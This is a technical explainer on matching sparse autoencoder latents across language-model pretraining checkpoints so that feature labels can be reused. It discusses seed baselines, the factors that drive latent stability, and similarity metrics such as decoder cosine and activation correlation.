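# Matching Sparse Autoencoder Latents Across Pretraining Checkpoints to Reuse Human Labels

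## Latents, labels and why a label does not carry over by itself

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what a language model computes internally. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few components, out of many thousands it has learned. Each component is called a latent. People or other language models read the texts on which a latent is active and write a short label for it, such as "text in Arabic script". But the language model changes as pretraining continues, and a new SAE for a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) comes without labels. Matching means trying to find which new latents correspond to old ones, so that the old labels can be reused.

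Pretraining is the phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one of those steps. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters for research on training. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved before training began, at ten early steps from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Between consecutive checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a model trains on about 2.1 billion tokens.

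Few developers publish anything comparable. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) list no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3, which is one reason they worked on Pythia and small GPT-2 models. A company that trains its own model can keep as many checkpoints as it likes.

Someone tracking a model through pretraining this way wants to know what has appeared since the previous checkpoint. Each new SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and many of them may capture things that a reviewer already described at that checkpoint. Matching is meant to let reviewers examine only the new latents.

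### What a sparse autoencoder computes

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activation vector $x$. In Pythia-160M it has 768 entries. The single units of a network are hard to interpret one by one: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE looks for more legible parts by describing $x$ in terms of directions, each of which can involve all the entries at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two equations, the encoder and the decoder:

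$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Let $d$ be the length of $x$ and $n$ the number of latents, which is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and the decoder adds it back. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of length $d$, one for each latent, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds one number per latent that acts as a threshold. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result $z$ is a list of $n$ activations, nearly all zero for any given token. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $n$ columns of length $d$, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$.

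For a single latent $i$, with encoder row $w_i$, threshold $b_i$ and decoder column $v_i$, the same equations read

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i v_i.$$

A latent consists of an encoder row, which determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and a decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. A dictionary is the full set of latents that one SAE learns at one layer of one checkpoint.

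Training adjusts the weights to minimize $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity so that few latents are active at once. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the others to zero and needs only the first term. Neither loss specifies what a latent should mean or where it should appear in the list.

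*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for an SAE's learned encoder-decoder component and "feature" for a property of the model that such components may capture. The distinction is useful because a model can have a feature for which a given SAE has no latent, and several latents can divide one feature among them.

### How a latent gets its label

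To label a latent, a researcher runs the language model over a large sample of text, records the latent's activation on every token, reads the passages where it activates most strongly, and writes down what they have in common. Xu and colleagues labeled latents this way, typically from the top 25 passages, and concede that the method is subjective and does not scale.

The passages that activate a latent most strongly can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic script made up 81% of all the tokens on which the latent was active, but 98% of those where its activation was high and only 25% of those where it was barely active. Someone who read only the strongest passages would have concluded that the latent was a nearly perfect detector of Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues therefore had an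 annotator rate interpretability using samples from the whole range of activation, which was so laborious that the annotator rated only 162 latents and neurons.

Language models now do most of this reading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the model wrote a short description. To score this label, they gave a language model only the description and had it distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. They found that labels based only on the top passages tend to describe those passages precisely but miss the rest of what activates the latent, while labels based on a sample spread evenly over all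 strengths can be too vague.

A label is therefore a hypothesis about one latent at one checkpoint, and it may have been too broad from the start. Gao and colleagues cite a case where the description "stop" gets a high score even though the unit responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The same description would also seem to fit a later latent that responds to a quite different use of the word.

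### Why the next dictionary arrives without labels

In practice a label belongs to a number: latent 3450 of a certain dictionary responds to Arabic script. The number is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make the point with a shuffled SAE. Take a permutation matrix $P$, reorder the encoder rows and thresholds to $P W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $P b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and reorder the decoder columns to match, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}$. The activations become $Pz$, the same numbers in another order, and the reconstruction does not change at all, because

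$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}Pz = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z.$$

The loss is the same for every one of the $n!$ orderings, so which of them comes out of training depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues give examples from two small language models that they trained on the same dataset from different random seeds, with a dictionary for each. For four latents of the first dictionary they looked up the latent in the second whose activations correlated best:

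| What activates the latent | Number in the first dictionary | Number in the second | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 3450 | 1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 2937 | 3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64 strings | 2357 | 2165 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 416 | 1901 | 0.92 |

They chose these latents for being easy to check, so the correlations are weak evidence about a typical latent. But the latent numbers are unrelated, as the argument implies. The same holds within a single training run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) rejects separate SAEs because the latent with a given number at step 0 has no relation to the latent with that number at step 600.

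If the latents were only renumbered, a search for identical weights would recover every pair, and we could move every label to its latent's new number. But two other changes also occur, and they have different causes.

**The model has changed.** This is what an observer of training wants to detect. Xu and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, one training step moves an activation vector by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is a bound on the gradient and $L$ measures how sharply activations react to the weights. But checkpoints are many steps apart, and over 1,000 steps the same reasoning allows 1,000 times as much movement, so it guarantees very little. Features can appear, merge or change their meaning between checkpoints.

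A latent can keep its number while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues start each SAE from the weights of the previous one instead of from random weights, so latent numbers persist from checkpoint to checkpoint. In one of their examples, a latent at the first checkpoint was active on the word "firm" in every sense, in "hold firm and cherish" as well as in "landscape design firm". By the last checkpoint, its top passages were all about companies. Retraining may have contributed to the change, but the more likely reason is that the model had learned to tell the two senses apart. If a reviewer had labeled the latent "the word *firm*" at the first checkpoint, that label would have been too broad by the last.

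**The SAE comes from a new training run.** This would change the dictionary even if the model had not changed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same finished Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights, and by their criterion only 42% of the latents had a counterpart. They attribute this to the loss having many local optima, so that different starting points lead to different solutions of similar quality. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the latents that fail to recur still reflect a structure that recurs across runs, but each run divides that structure into latents differently.

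Both causes produce the same result, a latent without a close match. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first dictionary responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scores well. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary responds to stray characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two is 0.10. Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, but if they had come from successive checkpoints, with the citation latent in the later one, an observer might have reported that the model had just learned about Supreme Court citations.

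A latent without a usable old label needs a new one whatever the cause, but the cause matters a lot for any statement about the model. To separate the causes, one can train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint from different seeds and measure how many latents match when the model has not changed. Suppose 42% match in this comparison and 38% match between two successive checkpoints. It would be wrong to report that 62% of the model's features are new, because only the gap of four percentage points could be an effect of the model's training, and even that might be noise.

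Some researchers avoid the problem by using one SAE for all checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trains a single SAE on activations pooled from every checkpoint. Each latent then keeps the same number across checkpoints, but training the SAE can't start until all the checkpoints exist, so the method doesn't work for following a run in progress. An SAE trained on one checkpoint also may not work on another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted an SAE to the final state of Pythia-160M's output matrix and applied it to earlier states of that matrix, but the SAE failed on the early checkpoints.

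### False matches and missed matches

A matching procedure can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the procedure accepts a pair even though the old label does not fit the new latent. A missed match occurs when it sends a latent to a reviewer even though an old label fits it.

A missed match wastes time because somebody has to reread the passages and write much the same description again. They may well notice the duplicate and correct the error. Until then, the missed match also inflates the count of new latents.

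A false match gives a new latent an old label, and nobody checks it because matching is meant to save people from inspecting matched latents. Labels are passed from one checkpoint to the next, so the wrong label also reaches every later latent in the chain. If 2% of matches are false, independently of one another, and no later step corrects them, about 18% of the labels that survive ten successive matches will have passed through at least one false match.

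A stricter similarity threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A loose threshold is good enough for a rough inventory of a dictionary, but not for finding capabilities or hazards that have just emerged, because false matches conceal the latents being searched for. Even a strict threshold tests only similarity, not whether the label still applies. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, compares the effects of matched latents on the model's output but leaves open whether a latent that passes this comparison keeps its label in the other dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise treat agreement between verbal explanations as outside the scope of their framework.

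### The steps

The procedure starts by training dictionaries with comparable settings at each checkpoint, and a second one from another seed on at least one checkpoint. The next step is to score the similarity of latents in successive dictionaries and assign matches under a stated rule and threshold. Chaining these matches gives lineages, which are unbroken sequences of matched latents across successive checkpoints. The last step is to check on fresh text whether the old labels still fit and send every latent without a valid label to a reviewer.

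Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, built lineages for two Pythia models, using independent SAEs at seven checkpoints. They had a language model label the 51 most persistent lineages of the smaller model from data at the final checkpoint. They did not test whether a label from step 1,000 would still fit at step 143,000.

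## Training comparable dictionaries and measuring the baseline match rate

Matching latents requires a dictionary for each checkpoint. There are four main ways to produce these dictionaries, and each affects the labels differently.

### Four ways to cover many checkpoints

The simplest design trains a separate dictionary at each checkpoint from fresh random weights. A label can then be reused only if its old latent is matched to one in the new dictionary. Because each dictionary depends only on its own checkpoint, training can begin as soon as that checkpoint exists, and the old latents do not bias which latents the new dictionary learns.

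Xu and colleagues instead start each dictionary from the weights of the previous one. Each label can then provisionally stay with the same latent number, although their "firm" latent shows that the meaning of a numbered latent may change. Dictionaries can also diverge from shared starting weights. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-70M from identical starting weights, changing only the order of the training data. Only 30% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. Those starting weights were random, though, and a dictionary that starts from trained weights probably changes less.

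Researchers can also train one joint dictionary, called a crosscoder, on many checkpoints at once. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al.) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit et al.) both do this, using activations from a large sample of text. Each latent keeps the same index at every checkpoint but has a separate decoder vector for each one, so it can grow, fade or change direction during training. A reviewer writes one label per latent and no matching is needed, though the label may fit some checkpoints better than others.

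The choice of checkpoints affects what a joint dictionary shows. *Learning to Read Out* fits joint dictionaries to 32 checkpoints of Pythia's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the model's last activation vector into a score for every possible next token. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the latents were strong early in training and weak later. Refitting the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02% for the same model. Adding a new checkpoint also means refitting the dictionary, and someone then still has to match the refitted latents to the old ones.

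Running an old dictionary on the new checkpoint takes the least work, because it requires no training and every label stays with its latent. But the old dictionary has no latents for features the model has acquired since, and those are what a reviewer most wants to find. It may also fail to reconstruct the new checkpoint's activations. The best evidence for this is the failure mentioned earlier, in which an SAE fitted to the final checkpoint could not reconstruct the early ones. That evidence is indirect, because the dictionaries in *Learning to Read Out* decompose unembedding weights rather than activations, and because someone following a training run would instead apply an early dictionary to a later checkpoint.

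The rest of the procedure assumes separate dictionaries.

### What to hold fixed

Two dictionaries trained with different settings may have different latents for that reason alone, so a low match rate between them would not show that the model had changed. Everything except the checkpoint should therefore stay the same: the layer and the exact place in it where the activations come from, the SAE type, the width (the number of latents), the sparsity, the text and its order, and the amount of training.

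Studies that compare dictionaries trained with different random seeds on a single model give an idea of how much these settings matter. Paulo and Belrose found that two such dictionaries overlap less when they are wider or have more latents active per token, and overlap more when they are trained longer. In Pythia-160M, they also found less overlap in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle ones.

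Gerasimov and colleagues measured how sparsity affects the overlap between dictionaries trained on the same GPT-2 activations. They call a latent stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. When they raised the number of active latents per token from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9% and the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. Raising this number partway through a training run to get better reconstructions will therefore probably lower the match rate, even if the model has hardly changed.

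Dictionaries trained with identical settings may still not be comparable, because activations can grow during pretraining and change the effect of the sparsity penalty. If all activations double in size, the squared error in the loss quadruples but the penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ only doubles. The same $\lambda$ then has half its former weight relative to the error, and more latents become active. Rescaling the activations to a standard size at each checkpoint avoids this. A TopK SAE is less affected because it fixes the number of active latents.

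The sampling method also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random sampling with a method that favors activations far from those already selected. On Gemma-2-2B, with the smallest sample, the activations chosen by distance were on average 29% larger than those in the full stream. Two dictionaries trained on such different samples would be a poor basis for comparing checkpoints.

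The random seed is easy to overlook because it seems arbitrary. Balagansky and colleagues reported good matches between SAEs on adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that trained those SAEs that they had all started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this. A shared seed could also improve matches between checkpoints. If all the checkpoint dictionaries share a seed but the control pair uses two different seeds, the baseline will be too low, and some real change in the model may go unnoticed. Using a new seed for every dictionary avoids this.

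### The second seed as a control

Write $m(A,B)$ for the share of latents in dictionary $A$ that have a match in dictionary $B$ under one fixed rule. Let $A_t$ and $A'_t$ be two dictionaries trained on checkpoint $t$ from different seeds. The same-checkpoint match rate $b_t$ and the match rate across checkpoints $c_t$ are

$$b_t = m(A_t, A'_t), \qquad c_t = m(A_t, A_{t+1}).$$

As in the earlier example with 42% and 38%, only the shortfall $b_t - c_t$ can be evidence that the model changed.

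A baseline $b_t$ measured only at the final checkpoint is probably too high for early ones. In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which is roughly what a model is at step 0. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of thresholds. The same-checkpoint match rate is therefore likely to be low at very early checkpoints and to rise as the model learns. If so, comparing two early checkpoints against a baseline from the end of training would make the model appear to change much more than it did. A second seed at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint is a reasonable minimum. For a comparison that supports a strong claim, it is better to have a second seed at both checkpoints.

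Many latents from the random GPT-2 received labels that scored well in automatic tests, so a dictionary can be full of plausible labels even if no other seed would reproduce it.

### How far two seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose used a strict test for whether two dictionaries share a latent. They computed the best one-to-one pairing of the dictionaries twice, once from the encoder rows and once from the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The 42% reported earlier for Pythia-160M comes from dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on 8 billion tokens. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared. They generally found more agreement in smaller models and in smaller dictionaries of the same model. Llama 3 8B is a larger model and also had a larger dictionary, so it is hard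 to say how much of the drop comes from the model.

Adding more seeds reduces the share of latents without a counterpart, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M and counted the latents that appeared in only one of them. The unmatched share fell from 58% with two dictionaries to about 35% with nine, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a larger study and got a more encouraging result. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, on a billion tokens in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They took one dictionary as the anchor. For each anchor latent $i$, they computed $\hat p_i$, the share of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries that contain a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The mean of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. This mean is also an average same-checkpoint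 match rate, because summing over latents first or over dictionaries first gives the same number. With $F$ latents in the anchor dictionary $A_0$,

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} m(A_0, A_k).$$

So in this setting a dictionary finds matches for about three quarters of its latents in another dictionary trained on the same model.

Comparing 96 dictionaries shows which latents fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues emphasize the split between the 52% of latents that are stable and the 10% that are unstable, but the other 38% fall in between. These intermediate latents must recur roughly 60% of the time for the mean recurrence rate to be 0.75. They also account for at least half of the latents that go unmatched in any single comparison. An unmatched latent is therefore more likely to be one that might have appeared with another seed than one that appears in almost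 no other dictionary.

If a latent at the new checkpoint has no match in the old dictionary but does have one in a second dictionary trained on the new checkpoint with a different seed, it is a better candidate for something the model has just learned. But even if the model hasn't changed, a latent that recurs with probability $p$ passes this filter with probability $p(1-p)$, which can be as high as 25%. With the GPT-2 figures, at most about one latent in eight would pass by chance, whereas one in four would have no match in the old dictionary.

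### What the unstable latents are like

The unstable latents in GPT-2 respond more to the spelling of words than to their function. One is labeled 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while a typical stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents whose labels scored reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. From the labels alone, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the right group 88% of the time. Someone with only the labels can therefore make a fair guess about which ones will be hard to carry over.

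Unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that the rarest latents in Pythia-160M tended to be the ones that no other seed shared. But they found quite a few unshared latents that were active often, so frequency alone is a weak guide to whether a latent is stable.

To test whether the unstable latents matter to the model, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

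This is reassuring for anyone who wants a general inventory of a model, because the latents most likely to lose their labels contribute little. But a reviewer looking for rare but dangerous behavior may still need to see one of these latents, since a latent that is active on a handful of texts almost necessarily has little effect on average loss.

Unstable latents from different seeds share a region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by approximating one dictionary's unstable latents using the main directions spanned by another dictionary's unstable latents. The approximation was nearly as good as one using the first dictionary's own directions. The individual latents need not match, just as two people can locate every town on a flat map using different coordinate axes.

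They built an artificial example to show that this mechanism is sufficient. It had 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. Each SAE also recovered the plane, but latents for the 20 directions in it recurred only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents fill about 60% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The researchers state that the experiment does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way. But it does mean that an unmatched latent is poor evidence that the other dictionary lacks the corresponding information. Several latents together may represent that information,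 which is why some researchers match one latent to a combination of others.

### Whether the baseline can be raised

A low baseline limits how many labels can be reused. If only 42% of latents match when the model has not changed, more than half of the labels are lost before training has any effect. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency, and that suitable design choices can make dictionaries much more consistent.

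Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. Despite the name, it uses the decoder vectors and not correlations between activations. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with decoder vectors $v_i$ and $v'_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|v_i\cdot v'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it pairs the latents as favorably as possible and averages the absolute decoder cosines. Song and colleagues report values of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

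Song and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. If a TopK SAE reconstructs its data perfectly, recovers the right activations from each reconstruction and sees sufficiently varied data, then any other SAE that does the same must have the same decoder vectors up to order and scale. Real SAEs fall short of these conditions. The main GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, for instance, leave about 11% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Song and colleagues accept that the theorem does not guarantee consistency on a real model, where a high value is only empirical evidence of it.

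Their experiments with artificial data show that dictionary width affects both how well an SAE recovers the true directions and how closely two runs agree. When the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were true directions, TopK SAEs recovered the directions almost completely (0.97), while a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63. With twice as many latents as necessary, each run still found the true directions (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because several latents could acceptably represent the same direction. With a tenth of the necessary latents, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it may well change during pretraining. A fixed width could become less suitable as the model learns, which is another reason to repeat the control at several checkpoints.

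On real activations, TopK does not look like the more consistent choice. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds with ReLU SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
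| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is far more stable, but with about 60 active latents its reconstruction is noticeably worse. It comes close to the sparser TopK version only with almost three times as many active latents. That tradeoff may be acceptable for someone who mainly wants to reuse labels. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise, with the best reconstruction in the table and fewer than half as many unstable latents as TopK with 64 active.

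Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a better dictionary by combining several dictionaries trained with different seeds. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a normal one and contained fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several dictionaries at every checkpoint, and nobody in these studies tried it across checkpoints. Whether it is worthwhile would depend on how much reviewers' time costs compared with computing time.

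### A match rate also measures SAE training

The baseline depends heavily on how long the SAEs are trained, as well as on the model and the type of SAE. Li trained six dictionaries on Pythia-70M from different seeds and tracked the share of latents in one that had a close neighbor in another, defined as an absolute decoder cosine above 0.9. This share rose during training but reached only 19.8% after about 200 million activations. Narrower dictionaries, with 2,048 latents instead of 16,384, reached 30.7% after about 100 million.

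These SAEs reconstructed the model's activations about as closely as public SAEs for the same layers, which had trained on 8.2 billion tokens. A researcher checking only reconstruction error would have had no reason to think these SAEs needed more training.

Ghosh and colleagues looked at the same issue from another side. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

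| Training activations | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The reconstructions were generally very close to the reference by 25 million activations, but the latents were still changing.

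This comparison suggests that if a team trained BatchTopK SAEs like these on 500 million activations at one checkpoint and 50 million at the next, it could expect less than a third of the latents to match even if the model had not changed. The match rate might be even lower with independent seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the seeds were independent, so the SAEs probably shared their starting weights, which tends to raise agreement.

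More training apparently doesn't entirely solve the problem in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the stable share kept growing, though ever more slowly, and the unstable share leveled off at about 8%. For someone planning a matching project, the most useful test is probably to train one pair of seeds for longer and see whether $b_t$ is still rising. If it is, shorter SAE training will mean more labeling work later.

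### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

Taken together, the seed studies seem to disagree wildly:

| Source | Dictionaries | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
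| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Nearest latent has a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Li | Pythia-70M, 16,384 latents | Nearest latent has an absolute decoder cosine above 0.9 | 19.8% |
| Song and colleagues | TopK SAEs on language models | Mean absolute decoder cosine, no threshold | About 0.80 |

The figure of 0.80 is a mean decoder cosine, and it is compatible with any match rate from about 33% to 100% at a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.8, all latents match at 0.7 and none match at 0.9. If a third of the pairs are identical and the rest have cosines just below 0.7, the mean is still about 0.80, but only a third of the latents match at 0.7. Comparing 0.80 with 30% therefore does not show that Song and colleagues solved the problem that Paulo and Belrose found.

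A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two decoder vectors, while 0.9 allows only about 26. Raising the threshold can only remove matches, and in the GPT-2 dictionaries it lowered the stable share for every type of SAE tested. Li's 19.8% might have been much higher at 0.7, but calculating that figure would require the full distribution of cosines.

Whether several latents may share a partner matters less. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed sharing, then repeated the analysis with one-to-one pairing and got almost the same set of matched latents. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two methods. The gap between 42% and 75% must therefore have mostly other causes. Requiring the encoders to agree as well may explain some of it, as may differences in the model, the dictionary width or the place in the network where the activations come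 from. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time between the two setups, so the gap remains unexplained.

For the same reason, $c_t$ should be compared with $b_t$ from the same project, using the same rule, threshold, width and training budget, rather than with a baseline from a published study. Computing both over a range of thresholds, say from 0.5 to 0.95, is worthwhile and takes almost no extra computation once the cosines exist. If the model really changed between two checkpoints, $c_t$ should fall below $b_t$ over much of that range. A gap that appears at only one threshold is more likely to be an artifact of the choice of threshold.

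## Scoring how alike two latents are

Most of the match rates so far are based on decoder cosine, which compares what two latents add to a reconstruction. But a label describes the text on which a latent is active, and two latents can add the same vector on different text. There are several other ways to score a pair, and a match means something different under each.

Let latent $i$ come from one dictionary and latent $j$ from another. For now, both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same checkpoint. As before, $v_i$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector, $w_i$ is its encoder row, and $z_i(s)$ is its activation on token $s$. A prime marks quantities from the second dictionary.

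### Comparing the weights

The decoder cosine of the pair is

$$c = \frac{v_i\cdot v'_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v'_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires only the two decoder matrices and no text. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given vector, but unrelated latents can score higher because real decoder vectors tend to crowd into parts of the space. The right threshold may depend on the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different widths and chose a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2.

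A latent's decoder vector can point in the right direction even though the latent is rarely active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that this can happen in a TopK SAE when the decoder vector is useful for reconstruction but other latents nearly always have larger activations and take the $k$ available places. In that audit, decoder cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with a measure of how specific the effect of switching off the latent was, so it accounted for less than half of the variation in that measure.

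A high decoder cosine can also come from shared starting weights. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, compared the decoder of an SAE for Pythia-160M before and after training. With the vectors paired as favorably as possible, the average cosine was 0.895, although the latents had come to respond to very different tokens. Training probably moved the decoder vectors only a little. Yang argues that any two large sets of random vectors will pair up almost perfectly, but this can't be right, because the best match among 2,048 random vectors, the number in that SAE, would have a cosine of about 0.12.

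The encoder cosine is the same formula applied to the encoder rows:

$$c_{\mathrm{enc}} = \frac{w_i\cdot w'_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w'_j\rVert}.$$

Encoder cosine is relevant to reusing labels because the encoder row helps determine when a latent is active. But it leaves out the latent's threshold and, in a TopK SAE, the competition from other latents, so two latents with identical encoder rows can differ in how often they are active. Two quite different encoder rows can also produce the same latent activations if they differ only along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary, so a low encoder cosine is weak evidence that two latents respond to different text.

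The strict test of Paulo and Belrose requires two latents to be partners under both the encoder and decoder pairings, and their cosines to pass set thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues explain why the thresholds are needed. A one-to-one pairing is only the best arrangement available, so both pairings can match the same two latents even when neither cosine is high.

### Comparing activations

To compare activations, one runs both SAEs on the same tokens. The centered activation correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with $\bar z_i$ as the mean activation of latent $i$ over all the tokens:

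$$\mathrm{corr} = \frac{\sum_s (z_i(s)-\bar z_i)(z'_j(s)-\bar z'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (z_i(s)-\bar z_i)^2\,\sum_s (z'_j(s)-\bar z'_j)^2}}.$$

Stecher and colleagues used this version for their lineages and accepted a match at 0.5 or above. Suvorikova and colleagues use the uncentered version, which does not subtract the means:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_s z_i(s)\,z'_j(s)}{\sqrt{\sum_s z_i(s)^2\,\sum_s z'_j(s)^2}}.$$

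The centered correlation is a safer default than $\rho$, because $\rho$ can be high for unrelated latents that are active very often. Two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all tokens, always with the same strength, would have a $\rho$ of 0.5 just because they often coincide, but a centered correlation of 0. The two measures are nearly equal for sparse latents. If two latents are each active on 0.4% of tokens, again always with the same strength, and share 80% of those tokens, $\rho$ is 0.800 and the centered correlation is 0.799.

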